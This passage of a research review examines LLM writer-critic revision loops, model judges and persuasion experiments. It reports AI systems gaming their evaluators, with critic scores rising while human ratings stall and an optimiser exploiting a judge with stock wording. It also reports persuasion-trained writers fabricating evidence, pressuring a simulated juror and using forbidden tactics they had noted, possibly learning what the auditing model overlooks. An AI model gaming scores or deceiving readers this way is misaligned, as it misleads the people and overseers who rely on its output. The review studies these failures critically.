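With the most successful of three sets of editing instructions, 36% of papers scored higher after editing. But 27% scored higher with no editing, so about three quarters of the improvements could be noise. These instructions also reduced the share of papers that scored lower, so the editing did have an effect, but Hatzel and colleagues classify it as small.

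No people reviewed the edited papers, so it is unclear whether they got better. The edits may have made good work easier to follow, or they may have raised the score without improving quality, which is known as reward hacking. CriticGen's 73% should be read with the same caution because it was not compared with the result of scoring unedited answers twice.

### Where repeated revision settles

If revision kept improving a text, more rounds would always be worth paying for. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, asked GPT-5.5 to revise 50 abstracts of machine learning papers ten times each, with no separate critic. They measured the edit distance between successive versions, which is roughly the share of the text that changed, and found that its average closely followed

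$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923\,t} + 0.0070,$$

where $t=0$ is the first revision. By this formula, 6.5% of the text changes in the first revision, 3.0% in the second and 1.6% in the third. After that only small adjustments remain, such as a hyphen added in one round and removed in another. With the randomness in the model's output turned down to zero, every abstract reached a *fixed point*, a version that the model returned without any change, after 2.6 rounds on average.

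Ending the loop when the edits become tiny is a stopping rule that takes little compute, but the text may not be as good as it can be by then. The fixed point depends on the model and the prompt, and this prompt told GPT-5.5 to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal. In the experiments with exact word counts, weaker models also stopped changing their text while a verifier was still listing its faults.

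Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the original, the first revision and the tenth revision for ten of the abstracts. It picked the tenth every time and gave it a perfect average of 5.0 for clarity, conciseness, style and accuracy. Conciseness rose by 0.3 points in the first revision, which made the largest changes, and by 0.8 over the nine small revisions that followed, which is a little odd. The later cuts may have been well chosen, or the judge may have scored the tenth revision higher because it could identify which version came last.

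Polishing can remove information that such a judge never scores. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, studied what a reader can still infer about the sender of a message after a model has polished it. They had four small models polish messages that people had rated for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and distress. Each model polished each message once. A classifier trained on unpolished messages then estimated the ratings from the original text and from the polished text.

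Llama 3.1 8B changed an average of 36% of the words in the messages. The classifier's toxicity estimates then kept only 42% of their original correlation with the human ratings, and its politeness estimates kept 67%, while its topic accuracy stayed at 98% of the original. Qwen3 14B changed only 10% of the words and lost little of this signal. Across all conditions, each additional 10% of words changed reduced the toxicity signal by 9.7 percentage points and the politeness signal by 7.8, but reduced the signal for irony, empathy, sentiment or topic by less than one point. Translating the messages into German and back changed 21% of the words and kept 92% of the toxicity signal, so rewording alone doesn't explain the loss.

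A reader who knows that everyone polishes their messages might learn to adjust for it. Chen and Chen tested this by retraining the classifier on polished messages, and it recovered 39% of the lost toxicity signal. Most of the rest was probably unrecoverable, because polishing had made mildly rude and openly hostile messages nearly identical.

Polishing tools are meant to remove rudeness, and many senders would be glad of it. But a judge that scores courtesy and fluency would count every one of these rewrites as an improvement, even when the reader needed to know how angry the sender was. The rewrites also narrowed differences in distress, in this case by raising it more in calm messages than in distressed ones. Two charities that polish their appeals might end up sounding almost equally worried, even if only one of them is about to close. The readers in this study were also models, so how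 much people would miss is still unknown.

### How well judges agree with people

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco et al., 2024) compared 11 models with human ratings from 20 datasets. Agreement varied widely depending on the quality being judged, the expertise of the human raters, and whether a person or a model had written the text. A single figure for a model's agreement with humans leaves out this variation.

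Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, gives an extreme example. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 news summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Scores from one model judge, Qwen2.5 32B, correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings but at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. A researcher with ratings from only one group would conclude that the judge was reasonably good or useless, depending on the group.

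Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings as badly as the model did. From the smallest judge model to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed at 0.05 or below. Narayanan doesn't claim that either group was right. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts saw each other's scores before a second round.

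Model judges are generally more dependable on questions with something close to a right answer than on overall quality. The summaries support this only in part. The judge's highest correlation with the experts was on factual consistency, at 0.61. But one expert predicted the others at 0.93 on that question, so the judge fell far short of a person. On relevance, which is more a matter of opinion, the judge scored 0.59 and so did a single expert. The judge came level with people only where people disagreed among themselves. (The experts' second round probably raised their agreement.)

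In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 21 model judges about 50,000 pairs of responses and asked which response was better overall, and then which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or detail. Two judges agreed on the overall winner 74% of the time and on single attributes 88% of the time. In one case, 19 judges compared two replies about home workouts. All 19 found the second reply more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the first more insightful, but the 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which reply was better.

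People show the same pattern. Seven raters compared 21 pairs on which the models had disagreed. They agreed with each other 92.8% of the time about attributes and 57.6% of the time about which response was better, where chance agreement would be 50%. Choosing hard cases lowers agreement about which response is better, but it makes the high agreement about attributes more striking.

In a writer-critic loop, advice can therefore describe a draft accurately and still not help. If the critic asks for a more specific email, the writer can supply one, and a judge and most readers will agree that it is more specific, but close to half of those readers may still prefer the old version.

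The judges also disagreed on some questions that sound factual. When two judges disagreed about the winner, they agreed on which response was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which was more accurate only 64.2% of the time. One of the judges may lack the knowledge needed to check accuracy. Judges may also tend to rate the response they prefer as more accurate.

Cao and colleagues made the judges fit a given audience better by changing how much each attribute counts. Across 17 datasets, reweighting the 87 attributes raised the judges' average agreement with the reference labels from 66.5% to 72.0%; these labels came from people, models or benchmark answers. In a smaller test, most of the benefit came from the first 128 to 256 labels. A charity could collect that many preferences from its own supporters, though the judge would probably still be wrong about a quarter of the time or more.

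Research is even harder for models to judge. Hatzel and colleagues tested six models with different review prompts. Averaged over the prompts, every model's scores were further from the human average than those of a program that gave every paper 2.5 out of 5. In *HindSight* (2026), a benchmark cited by Aguilar Martín, ideas that models rated as more novel were less likely to appear in later papers (correlation −0.29).

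### Judges that favour their own writing

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own output above text that people consider equally good. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found it in models that scored news summaries. The models could also pick out their own summaries more often than chance. Training them to do this better increased their self-preference in proportion.

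Recognizing their own writing may be only part of why models score it higher. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found that models scored text higher than people did when the text was predictable to the model, whether or not the model had written it. A model's own writing is usually predictable to it, so a bias toward predictable text would also raise the scores it gives its own writing.

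In several of the loops above, the same model or a close relative both writes and judges the text. In LLM Review, GPT-4o gave its highest scores to its own stories, although they did worse than a 3B model's stories on measures of novelty. Li and colleagues suspect self-preference, but GPT-4o is also a better writer than a 3B model. In the story loop, Gemma 2 2B paired with itself got the highest final score. Valdivia and Burelli think their rubric limited the bias, and the final score with the Llama editor was only two points lower, so this result is weak evidence for or against self-preference.

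Self-preference affects a comparison between drafts differently from a comparison between models. Suppose a judge's score is $S = Q + \beta M$, where $Q$ is the quality of the text, $M$ is how familiar it looks to the judge, and $\beta$ is the weight the judge gives to familiarity. Revision then changes the score by

$$\Delta S = \Delta Q + \beta\,\Delta M.$$

If the same model wrote both drafts and they are equally familiar to the judge, $\Delta M$ is zero and the bias cancels out. The bias inflates the gain only when revision makes the text more like what the judge would have written. That is a real risk when the judge is also the critic, because the writer is following the judge's suggestions. The risk is also high when a person wrote the first draft, as with the abstracts that GPT-5.5 revised, because the first revision replaces human phrasing with a model's.

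Using a judge from another developer removes only the bias specific to one model. Gemini's perfect scores for GPT-5.5's abstracts could reflect good editing or the two models' shared preference for how abstracts should sound.

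## Writing loops judged by human readers

Human readers can report whether they prefer a revised text, while a model judge can only estimate this, but far fewer experiments use human readers. Those that do usually include an unrevised draft, so readers' ratings can show whether revision helped. Most leave out best-of-n, the best of several fresh drafts, which is needed to tell whether the loop was worth the extra computation.

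### Scores that rose without the readers

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a critic's scores track readers' opinions as a loop runs. The study used 23 personal essays for college applications, collected in 2019, so language models almost certainly had no part in writing them. The same model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, served as both critic and writer. As critic, it commented on the essay and scored it from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details, style and overall quality. As writer, it saw those comments and scores and revised the essay. Five rounds produced six versions of each essay, including the student's original.

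The researchers hired 23 raters, all native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. The raters used the same rubric and sample essays as the models, so different instructions can't explain a difference between their scores. Three people rated each essay. No rater saw two versions from the same run, so they judged each essay on its own rather than against an earlier version.

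With GPT-3.5, the critic and the human raters gave the students' original texts similar scores. The critic's scores then climbed and stayed high, while the human ratings stalled and then fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other items, any improvement the raters noticed came in the first round, and later rounds sometimes undid it. The first round may have been worthwhile, but the next four mostly just raised the critic's scores. The loop did best on grammar and punctuation, which come closest to having fixed right answers and so make the critic's job most like a verifier's.

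Pan and colleagues print a GPT-3.5 run in which the scores rise on very little. A student describes leading a choral speaking team whose members fail to turn up for practice. These are the critic's scores for the first four versions:

| Version | Changes to the text | Style | Depth | Details | Originality | Conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's essay | – | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| First revision | New wording, hardly any new content | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
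| Second revision | Stronger words in the opening, two more sentences at the end | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Third revision | None | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The critic had asked for vivid sensory descriptions, and the first revision changed "Muddy water clung to my pants as I made each step" to "Each step splashed muddy water onto my pants". The critic then praised the vivid sensory descriptions and raised the score for details from 5 to 8. The two sentences that raised the score for depth to 9 restate the story's moral. The third revision left the text unchanged, but the critic lowered the score for details by two points.

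### What the critic had seen

To test whether GPT-3.5 was simply a poor judge of essays, Pan and colleagues had a second copy of the model score the same essays one at a time, with the same rubric but without the earlier drafts and comments. Its scores stayed close to the human ones, so GPT-3.5 could judge these essays roughly as people did when it hadn't taken part in the loop.

The researchers also varied whether the writer and the critic each had access to one or three previous rounds, which made four arrangements and 92 runs per model. The gap between the critic's scores and the human ratings was clear when both roles had access to the same number of rounds, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant.

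Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of a model with the same history share errors in interpreting the rubric, and that the loop then drifts towards essays that both overrate. But an essay that exploits the model's biases should also have been overrated by the fresh copy, which had the same biases.

Another possibility, which Valdivia and Burelli's story loop did not rule out, is that a critic that can see its earlier, lower scores expects the next version to be better. That would explain why the fresh copy was unaffected. It doesn't explain why the gap shrank when the critic saw three rounds and the writer saw one, since that critic still had plenty of history. With 23 essays per arrangement, a real gap could easily have failed to reach statistical significance, so the effect of *sharing* the history is the least certain part of the study.

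Whichever explanation is right, a cheap precaution follows. A fresh copy of the model, with no access to the conversation, should score the drafts.

GPT-4 showed a weaker effect. Its scores exceeded the human ratings in the middle rounds, but the human ratings rose in the later ones. Stronger models may be less prone to the problem, although a comparison of two models is weak evidence of a trend. Model judges in newer systems can still be exploited. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic prompt optimiser learned to open every explanation with stock vocabulary that raised the judge's scores but added no meaning. That experiment measured the judge's scores, not readers' opinions.

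The essay study included the unrevised essays for comparison but had no best-of-n baseline. Students wrote the originals, so the first round of revision also replaced human prose with a model's.

### Revisions that readers preferred

Human readers can still like a text after long optimisation against a model's score. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) revised machine learning papers in two stages. First, a model searched for a rubric whose scores predicted how many citations a paper would have after a year. Then one model scored a paper on that rubric and another edited it, for up to 120 steps. Each step started from the best-scoring version so far.

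Researchers and engineers who had a relevant PhD or were working towards one compared 364 revised papers with the human-written originals, without knowing which was which. Three people judged each pair, and the majority preferred the revision in 287 cases, or 79%. All three preferred the original in only 12. Counted vote by vote, the revisions won 74% of the time. (The confidence interval in the paper, 70.1% to 79.0%, fits this second figure and not the 79%.)

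The 120 steps didn't ruin the papers, although the essay experiment gave some reason to expect they would. There are several possible reasons, which the study can't separate. The models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were much stronger than GPT-3.5. They could only replace passages and couldn't change the tables of results, which limited the damage any step could do. The rubric also came from data on what happened to real papers, while the essay critic had only its own reading of a general rubric.

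The comparison also can't show that the loop was necessary, because readers saw only the original and the final version, and a single rewrite might have pleased them nearly as much. Without the repeated search, the gain on borderline papers fell from 3.33 points to 1.46, but those are points on the rubric that the system was optimising. Readers comparing two long papers could also miss a technical claim that had changed. Zhao and colleagues told the model to alter only the presentation, but they acknowledge that they can't guarantee it did.

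An older system, described in *Collective Critics for Creative Story Generation* (Bae and Kim, 2024), used GPT-3.5 as three critics with different personas. The critics each suggested one change to a story plan, to its theme, structure and ending respectively. A "leader" picked the best suggestion, and the model used it to revise the plan. In one plan, a woman comes home to an empty flat, and a critic suggested turning her loneliness into a character she can talk to. After three rounds, another model call chose the final plan from those produced.

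Three annotators compared each of 300 plans with a plan from DOC, an existing story-writing pipeline that ran on the same model without the critics. The annotators could also mark both plans as good, so the two figures for a quality can add up to more than 100:

| Quality | DOC, % | With critics, % |
|---|---|---|
| Creative | 57.3 | 84.3 |
| Interesting | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Coherent | 67.3 | 77.9 |
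| Relevant to the premise | 95.1 | 96.0 |

The DOC plans serve as a rough stand-in for unrevised drafts. The comparison did not include best-of-n sampling, although the system itself chose among several versions. The result for creativity is the least surprising, because the critics were told to ask for unusual themes and endings, and the annotators then judged whether the plans were unusual. The critics were not told to make the plans more coherent, so the gain in coherence is better evidence that revision helps. More rounds would probably have reduced that gain, since creativity rose and coherence fell over successive rounds in GPT-4's comparisons of the plans.

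Bae and Kim also revised the finished stories, one sentence at a time. In one revision, "raised an eyebrow" became "arched an incredulous eyebrow". The annotators rated such changes as more creative, by 89% to 71%, though a professional editor might well have preferred the original.

### Revising or choosing?

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,282 paragraphs that language models had written and professional writers had corrected for faults such as clichés and overblown prose. They used 1,000 of these to train a reward model to predict writing quality and an editing model to find and replace weak phrases. The editing model produced 20 versions of each draft, the reward model scored them, and the researchers discarded any that scored below the draft.

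Nine professional writers, recruited through leading American creative writing programmes, ranked three versions of 100 texts: the first draft, an edit picked at random and the edit with the highest score. The texts, written by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, included fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. Three writers ranked each set. The average rank, where 1 is best, was 2.26 for the first draft, 2.09 for the random edit and 1.58 for the top-scoring edit. The top-scoring edit came first in every genre.

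Editing alone improved the average rank by 0.17, and using the reward model to choose the best edit improved it by another 0.51, three quarters of the total gain. The 0.17 probably slightly overstates the effect of editing, because the random edit seems to have been drawn only from edits that had already scored higher than the draft. There was also no comparison with 20 fresh drafts. Choosing the best of those with the same reward model might have produced an equally good text without any editing.

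The reward model's score predicted these writers' preferences well only when the difference was large. When two versions scored within half a point of each other on a scale of 1 to 10, a writer preferred the higher-scoring one 55% of the time, barely above chance. When the gap was more than three points, a writer preferred the higher-scoring one 80% of the time. A loop that stops after the score rises by a few tenths would therefore often stop on a version that a writer likes no better.

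The score also reflects a particular group's taste. In a separate test on existing comparisons, the same reward model agreed with preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site only 51% of the time. Some of the disagreement may be noise in the public votes. But a charity that used this reward model would be fitting its writing to the taste of creative writing graduates, who may not be the people who donate.

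Revision can also help after someone has chosen the best draft. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, had three chatbots answer questions about listed companies. Across a pilot and a main survey, 411 finance professionals chose the best answer to each question and wrote what they liked about it and what they would change. A model then revised the answers. For 50 questions on which the experts had agreed most, 100 other professionals rated the winning answer and two revisions of it, blind and side by side.

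The winning answers averaged 6.87 out of 10, and the revisions averaged 7.33 and 7.29. Both gains are statistically significant but small, at about a fifth of the standard deviation of the ratings. Experts had already chosen each winning answer as the best of three, so the baseline was stronger than an ordinary first draft. The study doesn't show whether choosing from a few more answers would have raised the ratings as much as revising the winner did.

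Revision raised the weakest answers by up to 4 points, barely changed those rated around 7 or 8, and lowered those rated 9 or 10 by 2.2 on average. In one example, all nine experts had picked the same answer about T-Mobile's profit margins, but the second group rated it only 5.7. A revision based on the experts' comments scored 8.3. Ling and colleagues think needless restructuring diluted the answers that were already strong. Valdivia and Burelli suspected something similar when stories that had scored close to 100% got worse in later rounds.

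Chance exaggerates this pattern. An original that happens to draw high ratings will appear to lose from revision even if it is no better than the others. The correlation between an original's rating and its gain was −0.90, but two unrelated sets of equally spread ratings would already give

$$\operatorname{corr}(X,\,Y-X) = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx -0.71,$$

where $X$ is the original's rating and $Y$ the revision's. The sensible policy is probably still to revise weak drafts and leave strong ones alone, as Ling and colleagues recommend. Someone then has to decide which drafts are weak, and if a model does this, the loop again depends on a critic's score.

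Nobody in the second group was assigned to check the facts. Most of the revisions added or changed tables and summaries, which stand out when three answers appear side by side. Ling and colleagues warn that this layout may discourage close reading and that revision can introduce false information. A made-up profit margin in a neat table could raise the rating, as the sandwiches did for the fundraising email.

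### How much the advice adds

For one kind of revision in the finance study, the model received a summary of the experts' written critiques. For the other, it received only the three original answers and the result of the experts' vote, and had to infer what made the winning answer better. The critiques took the experts much longer than the votes, but both kinds of revision received nearly the same average ratings.

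On individual questions, the revision based on critiques had the highest rating on 22 of the 50, the unrevised answer on 18, and the revision based on votes on 10. Votes worked better when an answer needed cutting. In one case, the revision based on votes cut the answer from 1,643 words to 478, while the revision based on critiques kept most of the answer's digression. The study did not test revision without expert input, so the model might have done just as well revising on its own.

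*CraftAlign* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of short stories, had better controls for this question. It aimed to make stories by language models read more like human ones. The system estimates 304 features of a story, such as how directly it explains its theme and whether events run in order. A second model uses these features to estimate whether a person or an AI wrote the story. The system then looks for up to five changes that would move the story towards the human pattern, and turns them into instructions for an editor model, which rewrites the whole text.

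Eight reviewers read 20 sets of five versions and picked the two in each set that seemed most like natural human writing. Random picking would select each version 40% of the time.

| Version | Selected by reviewers, % |
|---|---|
| Story by a human author | 73.8 |
| Revised with CraftAlign's instructions | 45.6 |
| Revised with only a general request to sound human | 30.6 |
| Revised with random instructions | 25.6 |
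| Unrevised AI story | 24.4 |

There were as many random instructions as CraftAlign instructions, and both came from the same list, so the content of the advice mattered, and a second attempt with more detailed instructions can't explain the difference. All eight reviewers picked the CraftAlign version more often than the unrevised story, and seven of the eight picked it more often than the version revised with a general request. The test didn't include a best-of-n comparison, which would have been easy to add because the system can already score any story for how human it looks.

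But a story can look human without being good. In the example that Yang, Xu and colleagues print, a trapeze artist who lives in the dome of a theatre drops a note to the manager. CraftAlign's version adds that the note landed "near the bottom margin of the page" and moves part of the story into the present tense, producing "Aurelian lives in that vaulted hemisphere for eleven years". Five of the eight reviewers picked this version as one of the two most human, the highest number for any AI version in the study. Perhaps they took the oddities for a person's experiments or mistakes. Readers looking for a good story might have chosen a different version.

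### Passing the reviewers and pleasing the readers

In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) had readers compare a loop's English translations with professional ones, using the openings of 15 recent novels in French, Polish and Japanese. One AI agent, Codex (running GPT-5.4), translated each passage and checked it for faithfulness. Another, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.6), reviewed its voice and style. If either review found a major problem, the passage went back for revision, usually up to twice. The assembled text then went through a similar review for overall quality and consistency.

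The 15 readers read between 12 and 120 books a year, mostly in English. Each read about 30 pages of two novels in both the AI translation and the published human translation, without knowing which was which. After a day's break, they compared the two translations of the same pages in passages of about 300 words.

| Comparison | Preferred the human translation | Preferred the AI translation |
|---|---|---|
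| Whole excerpts | 19 | 11 |
| Short passages | 522 | 250 |

The preference is statistically significant for passages but not for whole excerpts. The readers also rated the human translations higher for smoothness and acceptability as published books. Many were still content with the AI versions, and 54% of the ratings for these showed a moderate or strong wish to keep reading, compared with 66% for the human ones.

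The readers correctly identified the AI version in 17 of 30 cases, hardly better than chance. They tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human. The belief may have influenced their preference, or they may have assumed that the better text was human. Because they guessed so poorly, knowing the true source can't explain much of their overall preference for human translations.

So a translation could pass the automatic reviews, and readers would still prefer the human translation about two times in three. The reviews looked for major problems, and a passage without any can still be flat. The AI translations also varied more in quality within a book than the human ones did. All the automatic measures Ferstler and colleagues tried, including model judges, rated the AI translations above the human ones, so a loop that used those measures to decide when to stop would have stopped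 too early for these readers.

None of this shows whether the reviews helped, because the 15 readers never saw a draft from before the reviews, or a choice among several drafts. The closest evidence is a blind vote that Ferstler and colleagues held on 16 other books to choose their system. The six raters were five of the researchers and a colleague. The version with repeated reviews won 5 votes, and four simpler versions, each a translation followed by post-editing, won 4, 3, 3 and 1. With so few votes, five equally good systems could easily have produced that result.

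## Experiments that measure persuasion

A text that readers prefer may not change their minds. To find out whether it does, researchers ask people how far they agree with a statement, for instance on a scale from 0 to 100, show them the text and ask again. Opinions can also shift for other reasons, so a randomly chosen control group answers the same questions without reading the text. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average agreement afterwards,

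$$E = \bar{A}_{\text{text}} - \bar{A}_{\text{control}},$$

and the earlier ratings make the estimate more precise.

This turns a matter of opinion into a fact about a particular group of people, but a noisy and expensive one. Suppose that people who start with the same view give final ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ points between two drafts, at the usual 5% significance level, each draft needs about

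$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 20^2}{\delta^2}$$

readers. That is about 1,600 for a difference of two points and 25,000 for half a point. Few loops could pay for this after every round, so something cheaper has to estimate the effect while the loop runs.

The easiest way to estimate how persuasive a text will be is to ask a critic to predict it, but models have been poor at such predictions. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) showed models pairs of similar tweets from the same company account and asked which had received more likes. GPT-4o chose correctly 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and 62% after seeing ten examples. Human experts may do little better. At one large company, the budgets marketers set for more than 1,000 advertisements correlated at most 0.21 with any measure of the advertisements'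 success, although budgets depend on more than expected success.

### Replies chosen by measured opinion change

A reward model trained on measured changes of opinion is a substitute based on better evidence. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested one in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, as part of three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a position on one of 707 political issues, chatted with one of 19 models instructed to argue for that position, and rated their agreement again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average.

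Some participants read a 200-word message instead of chatting, which is closer to reading a fundraising email. A chat with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points (41%) more than its message did, so the message moved them by about seven points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the GPT-4o chats' effect remained.

The researchers built the reward model by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations whose effect they had measured. It learned to predict how much the person's opinion would change, based on the conversation so far. At each turn of a new conversation, the writer model produced at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This best-of-n method was also used with the reward model for writing quality, which had learned from professional writers' judgements.

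The researchers first tried this on two "chat-tuned" Llama 3.1 models, with 8B and 405B parameters, which had been trained only for general conversation. Choosing replies with the reward model raised their persuasive effect by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The 8B model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain is solid evidence because it was measured from new participants' opinions, not from the reward model's own scores.

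Other changes had effects of a similar size or larger. In this table, both columns are in percentage points:

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks replies, chat-tuned models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Reward model picks replies, commercial models | +0.63 | – |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, chat-tuned models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
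| Prompt to argue with facts and evidence | +2.29 | −10 to −16 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Information about the participant | +0.43 | – |

Prompting models to use facts and evidence made them more persuasive than prompting them to "be as persuasive as you can". The improvement was as large as the reward model's, without needing 56,000 conversations or 12 drafts per turn. The gain of 2.29 is an average over all models, while the fall in accuracy was measured only in the two most persuasive ones. The gains from the prompt and the reward model may well add up, because the reward model chose only among replies to the same prompt.

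Some prompts based on theories of persuasion did worse than the plain instruction. One instructed the model to appeal to the listener's moral values, and another to draw out the listener's views before arguing. A critic that draws on these theories might recommend either technique, so its advice could sound expert and still make a message less persuasive.

The reward model helped commercial models less, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike, which left less to gain from choosing the best one.

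Conversations with more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per claim across the prompts. The reward model's choices contained only 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at that rate accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points, so the reward model must have selected for something else as well.

The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for an average condition. They also produced 22.1 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16%. That is roughly six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

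The false claims may not be what persuaded people. Telling the 405B model to use fabricated information did not make it significantly more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues got better evidence by comparing all the conditions. After they accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more false claims were not more persuasive. Falsehoods may therefore be a by-product of making many claims, and if so, removing them might reduce persuasion only slightly.

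### Training against a simulated juror

Measured opinions are too slow and expensive for most training runs, so researchers often simulate the listener. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used 1,221 cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, tried between 1674 and 1913. The writer plays the prosecutor and receives a list of the evidence. Another model, Qwen3.5 35B, plays the juror. The prosecutor makes three arguments, and after each one the juror states a probability of guilt, $\mu_t$. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the writer's reward is the juror's total change of belief,

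$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0.$$

This reward does not depend on whether the arguments are true. With a "stubborn" juror, who starts at a 10% probability of guilt, 100 training steps raised the average change in that probability from 0.49 to 0.86 for a 4B writer and from 0.37 to 0.86 for an 8B one, out of a possible 0.90. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In one theft case, tried no later than 1913, the trained prosecutor cited surveillance video from a public house, though such video did not yet exist.

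The tactics most strongly associated with a high final belief in the juror included fabrication, distorting real evidence and telling the juror what to believe. Logical argument was also associated with high belief, so the reward did not specifically favour dishonesty, though it gave the writers no reason to avoid it. Some of the fabrication was probably unintended. As training went on, the writers got worse at recognising their own fabrications, even though the later ones were easier to spot.

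The best remedy that Wei and colleagues found combines three measures:

- The prompt lists 31 permitted tactics and 11 forbidden ones.
- Before the main training, the writer learns from 614 honest arguments by a stronger model, GPT-5.4 mini.
- During training, each forbidden tactic that an auditing model finds takes 0.3 off the reward.

The penalty reduced the number of forbidden tactics per game by 72% for the 4B writer and 60% for the 8B writer, while their persuasive effect still rose by 31% and 49%. Training on belief alone had raised it by 76% and 132%, so the writers trained with the penalty kept only about two fifths of that gain. The penalty reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced the use of false or distorted evidence.

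The prompt and the honest examples helped at first, but training without the penalty largely undid their effect. Some writers noted in their reasoning which tactics were forbidden and then used them. Training the writer to recognise fabrications made it nearly perfect at that task but hardly changed how often it used forbidden tactics.

The juror is the weakest part of the experiment. Under its instructions, any evidence the prosecutor reveals is always true, so an invented exhibit counts as fact and a rational juror should change its mind. A human juror could doubt the exhibit and would also hear a defence. The count of six fabrications per game is therefore poor evidence of how much lying would help with real people. The remedy's results are also open to doubt, because the same Qwen model played the juror, imposed the penalties and counted the forbidden tactics afterwards. Part of the fall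 in that count could come from writers learning what the model overlooks. Human annotators agreed with 95% of its verdicts, but they reviewed only 30 games and could see the verdicts while reviewing.

Other simulated audiences have produced the same pattern. In El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), training raised simulated sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. Deception and disinformation rose even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

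### Passing the text through again

None of these experiments revises a message in response to criticism. The 2024 study by Singh and colleagues came closer, because it put the same tweet through a rewriting model repeatedly. The researchers collected 1.57 million pairs of similar tweets, mostly from company accounts. Both tweets in a pair usually came from the same account within 45 days of each other, but one had many more likes. The researchers trained 7B and 13B models on such pairs to turn the less popular tweet into the more popular one.

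Another 13B model judged whether each rewritten tweet would get more likes, because nobody posted the rewrites. The judge had been trained on the whole dataset, including the tweets reserved for testing, and it picked the more popular of two real tweets about 81% of the time.

By this measure, the trained 13B writer improved a tweet 1.92 times on average before its first failure. When the researchers let it continue until it failed three times in a row, it averaged 3.87 improvements, and allowing more failures added almost nothing. GPT-4 levelled off at 1.11 improvements. Singh and colleagues conclude that repeated rewriting makes tweets more persuasive, but that the gains end around the third pass.

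Their head-to-head comparisons, scored with Elo ratings, support that less clearly. Three passes instead of one raised one version of their writer from 1293 to 1304 and lowered another from 1299 to 1287. Two passes lowered GPT-4 from 1213 to 1191. A lead of 11 points corresponds to winning 52% of comparisons, so the extra passes made little difference. GPT-4's rewrites also tended to lower the estimated likes of tweets that were already popular, much as revision lowered the ratings of the best financial answers. Likes for a company's tweets also don't show whether readers changed their opinions.

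A limited search found no experiment that randomly varies the number of rounds of critic feedback and then measures how much people's attitudes change. The nearest match, *Vibe Interventions* (Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues, 2026), tested apps for changing habits. Its 300 participants wanted to walk more, eat better or spend less time on screens. Claude Sonnet 5 built an app for each of 240 participants, and a randomly chosen half of those 240 could request up to three revisions.

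The option to revise had no detectable effect on how firmly people intended to pursue their goal. When the apps were not personalised, the estimated gain was 0.28 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.69. With only 60 people per group, the study could easily have missed a useful benefit. The procedure also differed from a writer-critic loop, because users gave the feedback and each revision rebuilt the app from its original plan without access to the current version. People who asked for more revisions were less satisfied, possibly because those who disliked their app had more reason to ask for changes.

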